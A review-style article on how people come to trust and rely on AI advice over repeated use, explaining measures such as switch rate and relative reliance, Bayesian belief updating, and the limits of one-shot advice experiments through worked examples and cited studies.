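# How people learn to trust AI systems over repeated use, and what one-shot experiments miss

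## Trust, reliance and calibration: what the words mean and how they are measured

People who use an AI system repeatedly learn how it behaves. A programmer finds out which kinds of bug it tends to introduce, and a doctor sees where it misreads scans. This knowledge should change how far they rely on the system, and researchers have studied extensively whether it does. Most of that research comes from psychology, human–computer interaction and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). Engineers had to ask the same question about autopilots and factory controllers before present-day AI existed.

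People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Both cases appear in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplies much of the vocabulary researchers now apply to AI.

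### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting a recommendation, handing over a task or leaving the autopilot on. Reliance also depends on things other than trust. An operator may trust the automation but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because setting it up seems to take more effort than it saves. Self-confidence, a person's estimate of the chance that their own answer is right, also matters a good deal, since someone with only moderate trust in an AI may still follow it on a question they know nothing about.

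Reliance can occur without trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best decision available. A client who trusts the adviser may also turn down a particular suggestion.

Experiments support this. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. An AI offered a prediction for every student and was wrong about four. Participants then filled in a trust questionnaire. Their scores correlated only weakly with how often their decisions matched the AI's (r = .25, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), accounting for about 6% of the differences between people. *Enhancing Understanding of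 Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, r = .425, which accounts for about 18%.

Trust can even be low where reliance is high, and the reverse. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because of its hallucinations (confident falsehoods), shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts highly but relied on them little, partly because of the social barriers to asking a person. Interviews cannot establish how common this pattern is, but these suggest that it arises because convenience and embarrassment affect what people do without affecting what they believe.

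Trust and reliance look much more closely linked in the experiments on automated plants that began this line of work. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant, choosing between manual and automatic control, and introduced faults as they worked. After a fault, trust fell over several trials and recovered just as gradually. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that a time-series model of trust and self-confidence that allowed for each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to use manual control. These figures need not contradict the weak correlation that Spillner and colleagues found, because Lee followed the same operators from trial to trial, whereas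 Spillner and colleagues compared different people on one questionnaire at the end of a session. A person may well rely on an AI more when their own trust rises, even if people who score high on trust rely on it hardly more than people who score low.

### Calibrated trust, over-reliance and under-reliance

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the system's capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. They use "resolution" to mean how finely trust responds to differences in capability. A person who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. They define specificity as the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment, as when someone trusts a translation program for menus but not for contracts.

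Over-reliance and under-reliance are errors in how people behave, regardless of how they feel. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes over-reliance as adopting a wrong output, or delegating to a system where delegation is undesirable. For example, a programmer over-relies by accepting AI-written code that has a security hole. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI when following it would have given a better result.

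Judging reliance one case at a time can count the bad outcomes of a sensible policy as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues discuss an example from earlier automation research in which a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%. Always following the machine is a good policy, yet about one decision in a hundred will count as over-reliance. If the machine's errors are random and no clue reveals them, the person can do no better than follow whichever of the two is right more often. It is reasonable to expect people to accept good advice and reject bad advice only if the errors have a pattern they could spot.

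### The advice experiment

The usual experiment takes its design from research on advice between people. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI, 20 of which used this sequential design. In the concurrent design, the participant sees the advice along with the question and answers once.

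Researchers summarise the results in several ways. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. It is easy to compute, but it mixes influence with coincidence, because a person and an AI that are both fairly good at a task will often agree anyway. The switch rate avoids this problem. It is the share of cases in which the person moved to the AI's answer, out of those where their first answer differed from it. Participants in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues agreed with the AI in 73% of decisions, but those who had given a first answer switched in only 35% of their disagreements.

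For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the AI's number that a person travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 40, hears 60 from the AI and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of 15/20, or 0.75. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it outright gives 1.

None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was any good. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair that does, and He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, use the same pair. In words:

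relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was at first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right answer ÷ all cases where the person was at first right and the AI wrong

Cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's advice are left out, because if the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

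Suppose a person working alone gets 60 of 100 two-option questions right, an AI gets 80 right, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 48 questions (60% of 80), only the AI on 32, only the person on 12, and neither on 8. Suppose also that the person keeps their answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

| Who is right at first | Cases | What the person does after seeing the advice | Right at the end |
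|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 48 | Keeps the shared answer | 48 |
| Only the AI | 32 | Switches in 24, refuses in 8 | 24 |
| Only the person | 12 | Holds firm in 6, switches in 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 8 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 78 |

Relative AI reliance is 24/32, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 6/12, or 50%. The switch rate is 30 out of 44 disagreements, about 68%. The agreement rate is 86%, but that alone doesn't show heavy reliance, because a person who ignored the AI would still have agreed with it 56% of the time.

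With 78 right answers, the person does better by 18 than when working alone, but worse by two than if they had always followed the AI. They lost eight right answers by rejecting good advice and saved six by rejecting bad advice. If they still rejected good advice eight times, they would have to keep their own answer in at least nine of the 12 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong to beat the AI. The most they could get right is 92, because in the other eight cases they and the AI gave the same wrong answer.

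Real scores can be far more lopsided. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin-lesion images each as benign or malignant, before and after AI advice. Relative AI reliance was 10% and relative self-reliance 86%. The dermatologists accepted the correction in 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and the AI right, and gave up a right answer in 82 of the 569 cases where the AI was wrong. That is a net gain of 57 answers in roughly 5,350, which matches the improvement of one percentage point that the study reports. By the same counts, always following the AI would have gained them about 15 points. (The experimenters controlled how often the advice was correct, so the 15 points describe this set of cases and not a clinic.)

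In the sequential design, answering first may itself change how people treat the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many real decisions involve no independent first answer. Spillner and colleagues compared the two designs and found more over-reliance among people who answered first, whereas an earlier experiment had found less. The direction of the effect is unsettled, but it would be unwise to compare rates from the two designs as if they measured the same thing.

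### Knowing the average and telling right from wrong

A person can know fairly accurately how often an AI is right without knowing which of its answers are wrong. The ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones is called discrimination, and it cannot be inferred from the overall amount of reliance. For example, if an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows it in seven, the person may get all ten right by overriding the three errors, or only four right by overriding three correct answers.

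The 100-case example shows the difference between the two kinds of knowledge. Someone who knows only the averages, 80% for the AI and 60% for themselves, should side with the AI in all 44 disagreements, since it is right in 32 of them, and will end with 80 correct answers. The person in the table could also partly tell when the AI was right. They switched to its answer in 75% of the disagreements where it was right and 50% of those where it was wrong, and ended with 78. Had they made the same 30 switches at random, they would have ended with about 74. They therefore gained about four correct answers through discrimination, but still finished below 80 because they kept their own answer too often overall.

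On that comparison, the dermatologists did not distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. They switched to the AI's answer in 10% of the disagreements where it was right and 14% of those where it was wrong. Küper and colleagues also report a test on which reliance was slightly stronger for correct advice, so the conclusion depends somewhat on the measure.

When judging aids such as explanations, it matters whether people get better at telling right advice from wrong or just follow the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the study did not detect a difference between the effect on following right advice and the effect on following wrong advice. If the AI is right more often than not, a general increase in following raises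 the share of appropriate decisions even when people get no better at catching its mistakes.

### What repetition can mean

In a repeated design, a person uses the same AI on many separate problems. Each problem adds to the AI's track record, meaning the successes and failures that person has seen. The record is clearest when the experimenter gives outcome feedback by revealing the right answer after each decision. A repeated design lets researchers compare what people learn with what an ideal learner using Bayes' rule would have concluded. In a multi-turn exchange, the person sends several messages about one problem, asking for reasons or objecting, and may grow more confident in a single answer without learning anything about the AI's record on other problems. Over months of ordinary use, people choose their own questions and often never find out whether the answers were right.

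Some experiments combine repeated use with multi-turn conversation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants five conversations with the same adviser, each about a different question and up to five minutes long, so that the adviser could build a track record. Ordinary use is harder to study. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, conversation records show what users say next, but mostly not their private beliefs or later decisions. A user who stops questioning the answers may have come to trust them, or may be checking them somewhere else.

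One-shot advice is a single recommendation that the person takes or leaves. According to *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, much existing research relies on momentary measurements of trust in simplified or static settings. Lee and See give a reason to expect that such measurements miss how trust changes with use. People tend not to use a system they distrust, so they get little evidence that could restore their trust. People who trust a system highly may monitor it less and so miss its occasional faults. Small initial differences in trust could therefore grow large.

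Studying how trust changes over repeated use requires a measure that is sensitive to those changes. In *Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues (2025) compared single rating questions, full questionnaires and trust games with 228 people who used a simulated AI for stock-market investments. Trust games are tasks from economics in which people show trust by how much they are willing to stake on another party. Only the questionnaires were sensitive to changes in trust. The trust games tracked changes in reliance, as might be expected, since they measure choices. An unchanged rating on a single question is therefore weak evidence that trust stayed the same.

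A short questionnaire may be enough. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, describes validation work in which scores on both a 12-item trust scale and a three-item version changed when researchers varied how trustworthy the system was. However, *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) points to the "question-behaviour effect", which suggests that filling in a questionnaire can influence what people do afterwards, including how much they depend on an AI.

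## What one-shot advice experiments can and cannot show

Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions use one-shot advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on conversational assistants, describes most research in the field as one-shot. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) calls the one-shot laboratory task the dominant paradigm.

An experiment is "one-shot" if participants get a single exchange with the AI on each problem, however many problems they work through. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) collected 7,200 decisions from 240 people on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. For each problem, participants saw one AI output and either accepted it or acted on their own. Because each person made 30 decisions, they could build up a track record for the AI, but they could never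 ask it to defend an answer.

Some influential experiments allowed only one decision. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm perform, including its mistakes, preferred human judgement even though the algorithm did better on average. Steyvers and Kumar, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, object that participants in such experiments chose only once and never learned the outcome. The results therefore cannot show whether people use AI advice selectively. In later experiments where people made many decisions, their reliance on the AI varied with their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and the AI's overall accuracy. In one of those experiments, their reliance came close to the best available strategy.

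Experiments can study repeated use without giving participants advice on a decision. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only the confidence an AI reported in its answer and predicted whether the answer was right. Their predictions improved over repeated trials.

| Design | What it can identify | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, one piece of advice | Whether something the experimenter varies, such as a label or a payment, changes how many people accept | Whether anyone learns or accepts selectively | The single-choice experiments that Steyvers and Kumar criticise |
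| Many problems, no outcome feedback | Whether people follow right advice more than wrong advice, and whether they infer the AI's accuracy from questions they are sure about | How they would respond to seeing its errors | Spillner and colleagues |
| Many problems with outcome feedback | How quickly beliefs and reliance move towards the AI's real accuracy, compared with an ideal learner | What happens when nobody supplies the right answers | Biswas and colleagues |
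| Many turns on one problem | How far reasons, objections and persistence move a person on that question | Whether the effect depends on a track record | The persuasion experiments that Jones and colleagues review |
| Many turns on many problems | Whether a track record changes how persuasive later conversations are | Which part of the conversation made the difference, unless the experimenter varies that too | Jones and colleagues |

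### Why one acceptance does not show over-reliance

Suppose someone believes that an AI is right on 85% of two-option questions and that they themselves are right on 60%. The AI disagrees with their answer. If the two make errors independently, the chance that the AI is the one that is right is

(0.85 × 0.40) ÷ (0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60) = 0.34 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 79%

and the person should switch. If the experimenter has picked a question that the AI gets wrong, the person ends up with a wrong answer and the experimenter records over-reliance. The label is correct about the outcome, but whether it points to any fault in the person is another matter. The argument that it doesn't runs as follows:

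1. A person who thinks the AI more accurate than themselves, and who has no evidence about the particular case, does best by following it.
2. Someone meeting an AI for the first time may reasonably think it more accurate than themselves.
3. On that first occasion, a person who would learn from the AI's errors and a person who never would both act on the same starting belief.
4. Both therefore accept the wrong answer, and the acceptance cannot show which kind of person the experimenter is observing.

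Separating the two takes repeated trials, possibly many. In a standard model of learning, a starting belief works like a set of imagined past answers. If the 85% rests on ten imagined answers, 8.5 of them right, then five errors in a row bring the estimate down to 8.5/15, or 57%, and the person should stop preferring the AI. If it rests on a hundred, the person should stop only after 42 errors in a row. So even someone who follows the AI through five wrong answers in a row may be learning at a sensible rate from a firm belief, though that leaves open why the belief was so firm.

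The first premise is the easiest to challenge, because people often do have evidence about the particular case. Someone who is right on 60% of questions overall may be 95% sure of this one. If that confidence is accurate, the chance that the AI is right when it disagrees drops from 79% to 23%, and switching is a mistake given the person's own confidence. An experimenter who records confidence before showing the advice can therefore detect over-reliance from a single decision to accept it. The advice may also contain evidence, such as an explanation that contradicts its own conclusion.

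People may also be careless, whatever they believe. Someone who clicks "accept" without considering the AI's accuracy does exactly what the argument implies a person with certain beliefs ought to do. Paying people for right answers helps to tell the two apart. Payment gives no information about how good the AI is, so if people follow it less when paid, at least some of the unpaid following probably came from saving effort.

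As for the second premise, a starting belief can be unreasonable. Someone who has just read that an AI performs at chance on a task has no good reason to expect 85% accuracy. Experimenters can ask participants for their belief before the first trial, but it is much harder to find out why they hold it.

### A hard case: questions chosen so that the AI is wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that seem to contradict this argument. The researchers asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers deliberately chose questions that it almost always got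 wrong. They argue that following advice that is nearly always bad cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

In the first two experiments, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 36% to 6% and from 44% to 3% when people could consult the AI. The next three experiments added payment for some groups. Paid participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. People had to ask for the AI's answer in every experiment except the last, where it appeared automatically.

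| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Among unpaid participants, those with the AI were right about a third as often as those without it. They were also far more confident. In Study 2, the only one to measure confidence, unpaid participants averaged 75.9 on a 100-point scale with the AI and 29.6 without it. The researchers had predicted that payment would do less to encourage "I don't know" responses when the AI was available, but the AI reduced these responses by a similar amount whether or not errors cost money.

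The near-disappearance of "I don't know", the main result, is weak evidence of bad judgement. Under the payment rule, answering had a higher expected payoff than declining whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. A participant who thought the AI was right 85% of the time would expect to gain seven cents per question by copying it. Without payment, a wrong guess had no worse consequences than "I don't know". So people who trusted the AI had little reason to decline in either condition. They didn't know that the researchers had selected questions the AI would get wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues describe no feedback on whether answers were right that would have let participants find out during the experiment.

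The loss of right answers is harder to explain away. People with the AI attempted more questions and still got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced answers that some of them knew or could have worked out. But average confidence without the AI was only about 30 out of 100, which suggests that people were unsure of many of those right answers. Under the first premise, people should give up an answer they are unsure of for one from a source they think is good.

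The effect of payment is, I think one can fairly say, the best sign of carelessness in these data.

 

With the AI available, paid participants answered more questions correctly than unpaid participants in all three experiments, although both groups drew on the same stock of AI answers. In the two studies where participants had to ask for advice, the paid groups also asked less often, for 4.93 of the six questions against 5.44 in Study 2 and for 4.53 against 5.27 in Study 3. Payment did not improve the scores of people without the AI in Studies 3 and 4, so the paid groups probably did not do better because they recalled the films better. Some of the unpaid participants' reliance on the AI therefore seems to reflect low effort. The paid groups still did worse with the AI than without it, perhaps because they sincerely believed it or because the ten-cent stake was too small.

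The design does not show whether "I don't know" answers would drop as sharply if the AI were usually right. The researchers also did not record whether people who overrode the AI had looked up the answer elsewhere. Three newer models they tried were often right on the easier questions, so the experiments measure how people respond to wrong advice but do not estimate how often people would receive it.

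Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), found that paying people for each right answer and giving them feedback changed overall performance, but a faulty AI still made them less accurate. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw said that participants consulted an optional ChatGPT window over half the time, and that when they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer over 80% of the time. Participants chose when to ask, presumably more often when they were unsure, so the 80% figure may not apply to wrong advice that people did not seek.

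### Answering before seeing the advice

Spillner and colleagues found more over-reliance on an AI among people who gave their own answer before seeing its prediction. In their experiment, 152 participants saw the prediction straight away (a one-step design) and 146 answered first (two-step). Answering first raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by a factor of about 1.6 (a coefficient of 0.46 in a logistic model, p = .001). This counts against the idea that asking for a first answer reduces over-reliance by making people think for themselves. The researchers suggest that people who had already put time into a first answer became more open to the AI's view. However, the result rests on four wrong predictions, and the stakes were imaginary.

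In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In one of three preregistered experiments, participants answered first and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their answer. People followed both right and wrong advice less than when it appeared alongside the photographs, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

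The two studies used different tasks and AIs of different accuracy, and only Kokje and colleagues withheld the advice from people who already agreed with it, so neither study refutes the other. But a lower rate of over-reliance does not necessarily mean better judgement. When the AI makes about twelve right predictions for every wrong one, rejecting right advice slightly more often can cancel the benefit of accepting wrong advice much less often.

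### What participants must know for an error to count

A more general objection comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information for an ideal reasoner to identify the best one. Someone who carries an umbrella because the forecast gave a 70% chance of rain has decided well given what they knew, even if the day stays dry.

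Their main example is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants see the details of 20 flights, with an AI's prediction of whether each will be delayed. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time and that each wrong decision costs them $0.50. Nobody tells them how common delays are, and the "confidence" figure beside each prediction could mean more than one thing. Even an ideal reasoner could not work out the chance of a delay from this information, so there is no best decision to compare the participants' decisions with. If people follow more wrong predictions when the AI also gives explanations, the researchers will still be tempted to report that explanations cause over-reliance.

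Hullman and colleagues applied this test to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021, and found it applicable to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. When participants have enough information, researchers can ask which step failed. People may start from a different belief than the researchers assumed, misread the display, revise their belief by the wrong amount, or choose badly given their revised belief. Seeing someone accept a single answer doesn't show which of these errors they made.

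By this standard, Marcoccia and colleagues showed that access to that AI caused people to answer those questions less accurately, but not that people decided badly given what they knew. Paid participants knew the payoffs, but the published procedure doesn't mention telling them how often the AI was right about obscure film details.

One could argue that researchers need to know how people behave without this information, because ordinary users don't get it either. Hullman and colleagues accept such studies as descriptive work and object only to the verdict that people chose badly.

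People also bring knowledge of their own, which an experimenter can handle by treating their first answer as part of the available information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, do this. They take the switch rate as a person's reliance level, and split the shortfall from the best possible score into two parts:

reliance loss = (best possible score − best score possible at the person's reliance level) ÷ value of combining

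discrimination loss = (best score possible at that reliance level − actual score) ÷ value of combining

The value of combining is the best possible score minus the score of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher.

In the earlier example of 100 questions, the person switched to the AI's answer in 30 of 44 disagreements and got 78 right, while the AI alone would have got 80. Suppose each case contained a clue showing who was right. The best possible score is then 92, so the value of combining is 12. If the person had still switched 30 times, but only when the AI was right, they would have scored 90. The reliance loss is therefore (92 − 90)/12, or about 0.17, and the discrimination loss is (90 − 78)/12, or 1. The person switched about as often as they should have, but not always in the right cases.

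Guo and colleagues point out a puzzle in earlier studies. People working with an AI often score below the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little, yet researchers attribute most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. Both findings can occur when people have trouble telling right advice from wrong.

When each person makes only one decision, researchers can't make this split for an individual, whose reliance level can only be 0 or 1. They can make it for a group by pooling people, but a group that follows the AI in 70% of disagreements may consist of people who each choose selectively, or of 70% who always follow it and 30% who never do.

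### Why laboratory rates may be too high or too low

Jones and colleagues describe two ways that experiments with first-time users could misjudge an AI's influence. They would underestimate it if people come to trust an AI more as they use it, because it proves accurate in some area or because they grow attached to it, but they would overestimate it if people are good at working out how competent an AI is, since participants never get the chance to do so.

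Testing people only on questions the AI gets wrong tends to overstate how many errors they would adopt in ordinary use. If people adopt 80% of the wrong answers they see, they end up with 80 wrong answers per hundred questions when the AI is always wrong, but only four when it is wrong on five in a hundred. Ordinary users can also check answers elsewhere and keep to tasks the AI has handled well before, and they may have more than ten cents at stake. On the other hand, people in an experiment know that someone will examine their answers, and they may be more alert than they would be at the end of a working day.

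According to *Annie, Are You Okay?*, conversation with an AI can improve appropriate reliance compared with a fixed explanation, but it can also produce over-reliance when the AI is wrong. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* argues that experiments on individuals cannot settle whether a whole community ends up with calibrated reliance, because people pick up habits of reliance from their peers.

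There is no agreed way to correct for any of this. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites recent reviews that found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions. A one-shot rate is best read as an estimate for early encounters with similar questions, and we can only guess whether the rate is higher or lower after months of use.

### The case for simple designs

Biswas and colleagues defend the accept-or-reject choice as a way to isolate one mechanism. In a longer exchange, the result also depends on how people edit, explore and divide the work with the AI. Someone who finishes with a good answer may have judged the AI well, or may be good at writing prompts. With one output to accept or refuse, researchers can relate the choice directly to the person's self-confidence and beliefs about the AI's accuracy. Biswas and colleagues limit their claim to delegation,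 in which the person lets the AI's output stand, and do not claim to study consultation, in which the person asks the AI for ideas and then decides for themselves.

They also argue that such choices are common outside the laboratory. Code editors show a suggestion that the programmer takes or ignores, and writing assistants offer the end of a sentence. This seems right, but a programmer sees many suggestions from the same tool and finds out that some of the accepted code fails. The example therefore supports giving one piece of advice per problem much more than it supports giving each person only one problem. Biswas and colleagues had each person make 30 decisions, so they could track how beliefs changed.

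One-shot experiments are harder to defend when people can question the assistant. A doctor who asks an AI why it ruled out a diagnosis may expose a bad argument or hear a persuasive defence of a wrong answer. Experimenters who exclude follow-up questions to keep the design clean remove both the chance to catch an error and the risk of being talked into it.

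## Learning how often the AI is right

The simplest thing people can learn by using an AI repeatedly is its average accuracy. Someone who sees it answer 20 questions, and finds out each time whether it was right, can estimate it. How much those 20 answers should change their mind depends on what they believed beforehand and how firmly.

### A rule for changing one's mind

The standard model of learning from the previous section, which counts a starting belief as imagined past answers, is the Beta–Bernoulli rule:

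belief after c successes and f failures = (S × starting belief + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

S is the strength of the starting belief, measured in imagined answers. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who puts the AI's accuracy at 85% and their own at 60%, sees the AI get four questions in a row wrong.

| Failures so far | Belief if S = 10 | Belief if S = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 1 | 0.773 | 0.567 |
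| 2 | 0.708 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.654 | 0.340 |
| 4 | 0.607 | 0.283 |

With S = 2, the person should stop preferring the AI after its first mistake, but with S = 10, they should still slightly prefer it after its fourth. Slow change can therefore be rational if the person had good reason to start with a firm belief.

The size of each change also follows from the rule. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, a new outcome shifts the belief by

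(outcome − current belief) ÷ (S + number of outcomes so far, including this one)

With a starting belief of 85% and S = 10, a first success raises the estimate by 1.4 percentage points and a first failure lowers it by 7.7. Some people react more strongly than this to a single error, but a person who expects success should always change their estimate more after a failure than after a success. Later outcomes change the estimate less than early ones because they join a longer record. After n outcomes, the starting belief has a weight of S ÷ (S + n). For S = 10, that is a half after ten outcomes and a tenth after ninety.

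All this assumes that the AI's accuracy stays the same, so that an old answer is as informative as a new one. But people seem to give recent answers more weight. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid and estimated its reliability after every decision. Their estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it, and the most recent outcomes had a large effect on them. Giving recent outcomes extra weight is a mistake if accuracy is fixed but sensible if it might have changed.

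### Moving half as far as the rule

Biswas and colleagues compared people's beliefs with this rule in an experiment with 240 people. Each person worked through ten problems in each of three tasks, in varying order. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right on 30% of the grammar problems, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about images. After each decision, participants saw the right answer next to the AI's and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

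To apply the rule, the researchers needed to measure S, the firmness of each person's starting belief. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right, and what they would believe if it was wrong. Under the rule, the gap between the two replies equals 1 ÷ (S + 1). Someone who says 86% and 77% has an S of about 10, while someone who says 90% and 57% has an S of about 2.

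Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the rule implied. The estimate was 0.52 of the implied change for people whose hypothetical replies passed the strictest checks, and 0.47 to 0.49 when the researchers relaxed the checks or assumed a value of S for people whose replies made no sense.

Suppose a person with a starting belief of 85% and S = 10 uses the grammar AI for ten trials, and it gets three right. An ideal learner with that starting belief would end at 57.5%, and someone taking half-sized steps would end at about 71%. Both are far above the true 30%. About two-thirds of the second person's remaining error comes from the firm starting belief and the short track record, and the other third comes from updating too slowly.

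The benchmark is also a little unusual, since S came from the participants themselves. Updating at half the Bayesian rate means that they moved about half as far as their own replies had implied they would. They may have been slow to learn, or they may have overestimated in advance how much one answer would affect them. Asking people to imagine an error and then restate their belief tends to encourage them to report a large change. The comparison also does not test whether people were reasonable to hold their starting beliefs as firmly as they did. Someone who is almost certain from the outset, and says so, can match the Bayesian rule while hardly learning anything.

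### Reports that did not move

An average of half a step could mean that everyone takes half-sized steps, or that people sometimes take a full step and sometimes none. *The Belief Update Gate*, an August 2026 reanalysis of the same data, found that 67.3% of the changes in reported belief were exactly zero. About another 9% were smaller than five points.

The reanalysis measured updating by a slope: how many points reports moved for each point of change under the rule. The slope was 0.494 over all the reports that the researchers could compare with the rule, and 0.949 among reports that moved at all, close to the ideal value of 1. But selecting only the reports that moved can make people look like better learners than they are, so the higher slope does not establish that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention.

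Suppose the rule implies a drop of five points after each of four failures. A participant's private belief drops by only 2.5 points each time, and they move the slider only when it is ten points away from that belief. Their first three reports show no change, and the fourth drops by ten points. Over the four trials, the reports fall by ten points where the rule implies 20, which correctly shows that the participant learns at half the rate the rule implies. Anyone who looked only at the fourth trial would see a drop of ten points where the rule implies five, and would conclude that the participant overreacts. *The Belief Update Gate* therefore presents the 0.949 as a description of the reports, not as an estimate of how fast people learn.

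There are at least three explanations for the zeros:

- **Inertia.** The person's belief really stayed where it was.
- **Rounding.** The belief moved by too little for the person to bother reporting it. A person at 85% with S = 10 should gain only 1.4 points from a success, and few people think about an AI's accuracy that precisely.
- **Fatigue.** Participants gave four ratings after every trial (the AI's chance of being right, their self-confidence and two questions about trust), which makes 120 over the experiment. Some may have stopped adjusting them.

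The data do not distinguish well between these explanations. People changed their reports more often when an outcome was further from what they expected, which fits rounding but also fits people updating only when surprised. They changed their reports in 36–37% of the first three trials of a task and in roughly 29–33% of later ones. This decline could reflect fatigue, but rounding could also explain it, because the rule's steps shrink as the record grows and rounding would hide more of them.

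The participants whose reports never changed in all 30 trials probably had something to learn, since the outcomes they saw were about as surprising as everyone else's. At the end of a task, their stated beliefs were on average 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 for the other participants, although the two groups had started about equally far off. If their reports reflected their beliefs, they failed to learn what the others partly learned about the AI's accuracy.

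Research on how people estimate probabilities outside AI supports taking the reporting explanations seriously. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* (2024), people changed their reported estimate once every 1.4 observations on average. In an earlier experiment by Gallistel and colleagues, where changing an estimate took time, they did so once every 18.1 observations. *Further perceptions of probability* likewise found that whether estimates move in occasional jumps depends on how people give their responses and what they know about the task beforehand. A long run of identical reports may therefore result from the slider, even if people's beliefs are changing. It would help if repeating the last estimate took as much effort as changing it, as it did in the ship experiments, where the slider's default position was 50.

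### From belief to reliance

Learning an AI's accuracy is only useful if it changes what people do. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the odds of delegating were about 21% higher when people's belief about the AI's accuracy was ten points higher, and about 14% lower when their self-confidence was ten points higher, holding the other constant. Belief mattered most in the grammar task and least in the image task, where people delegated often anyway.

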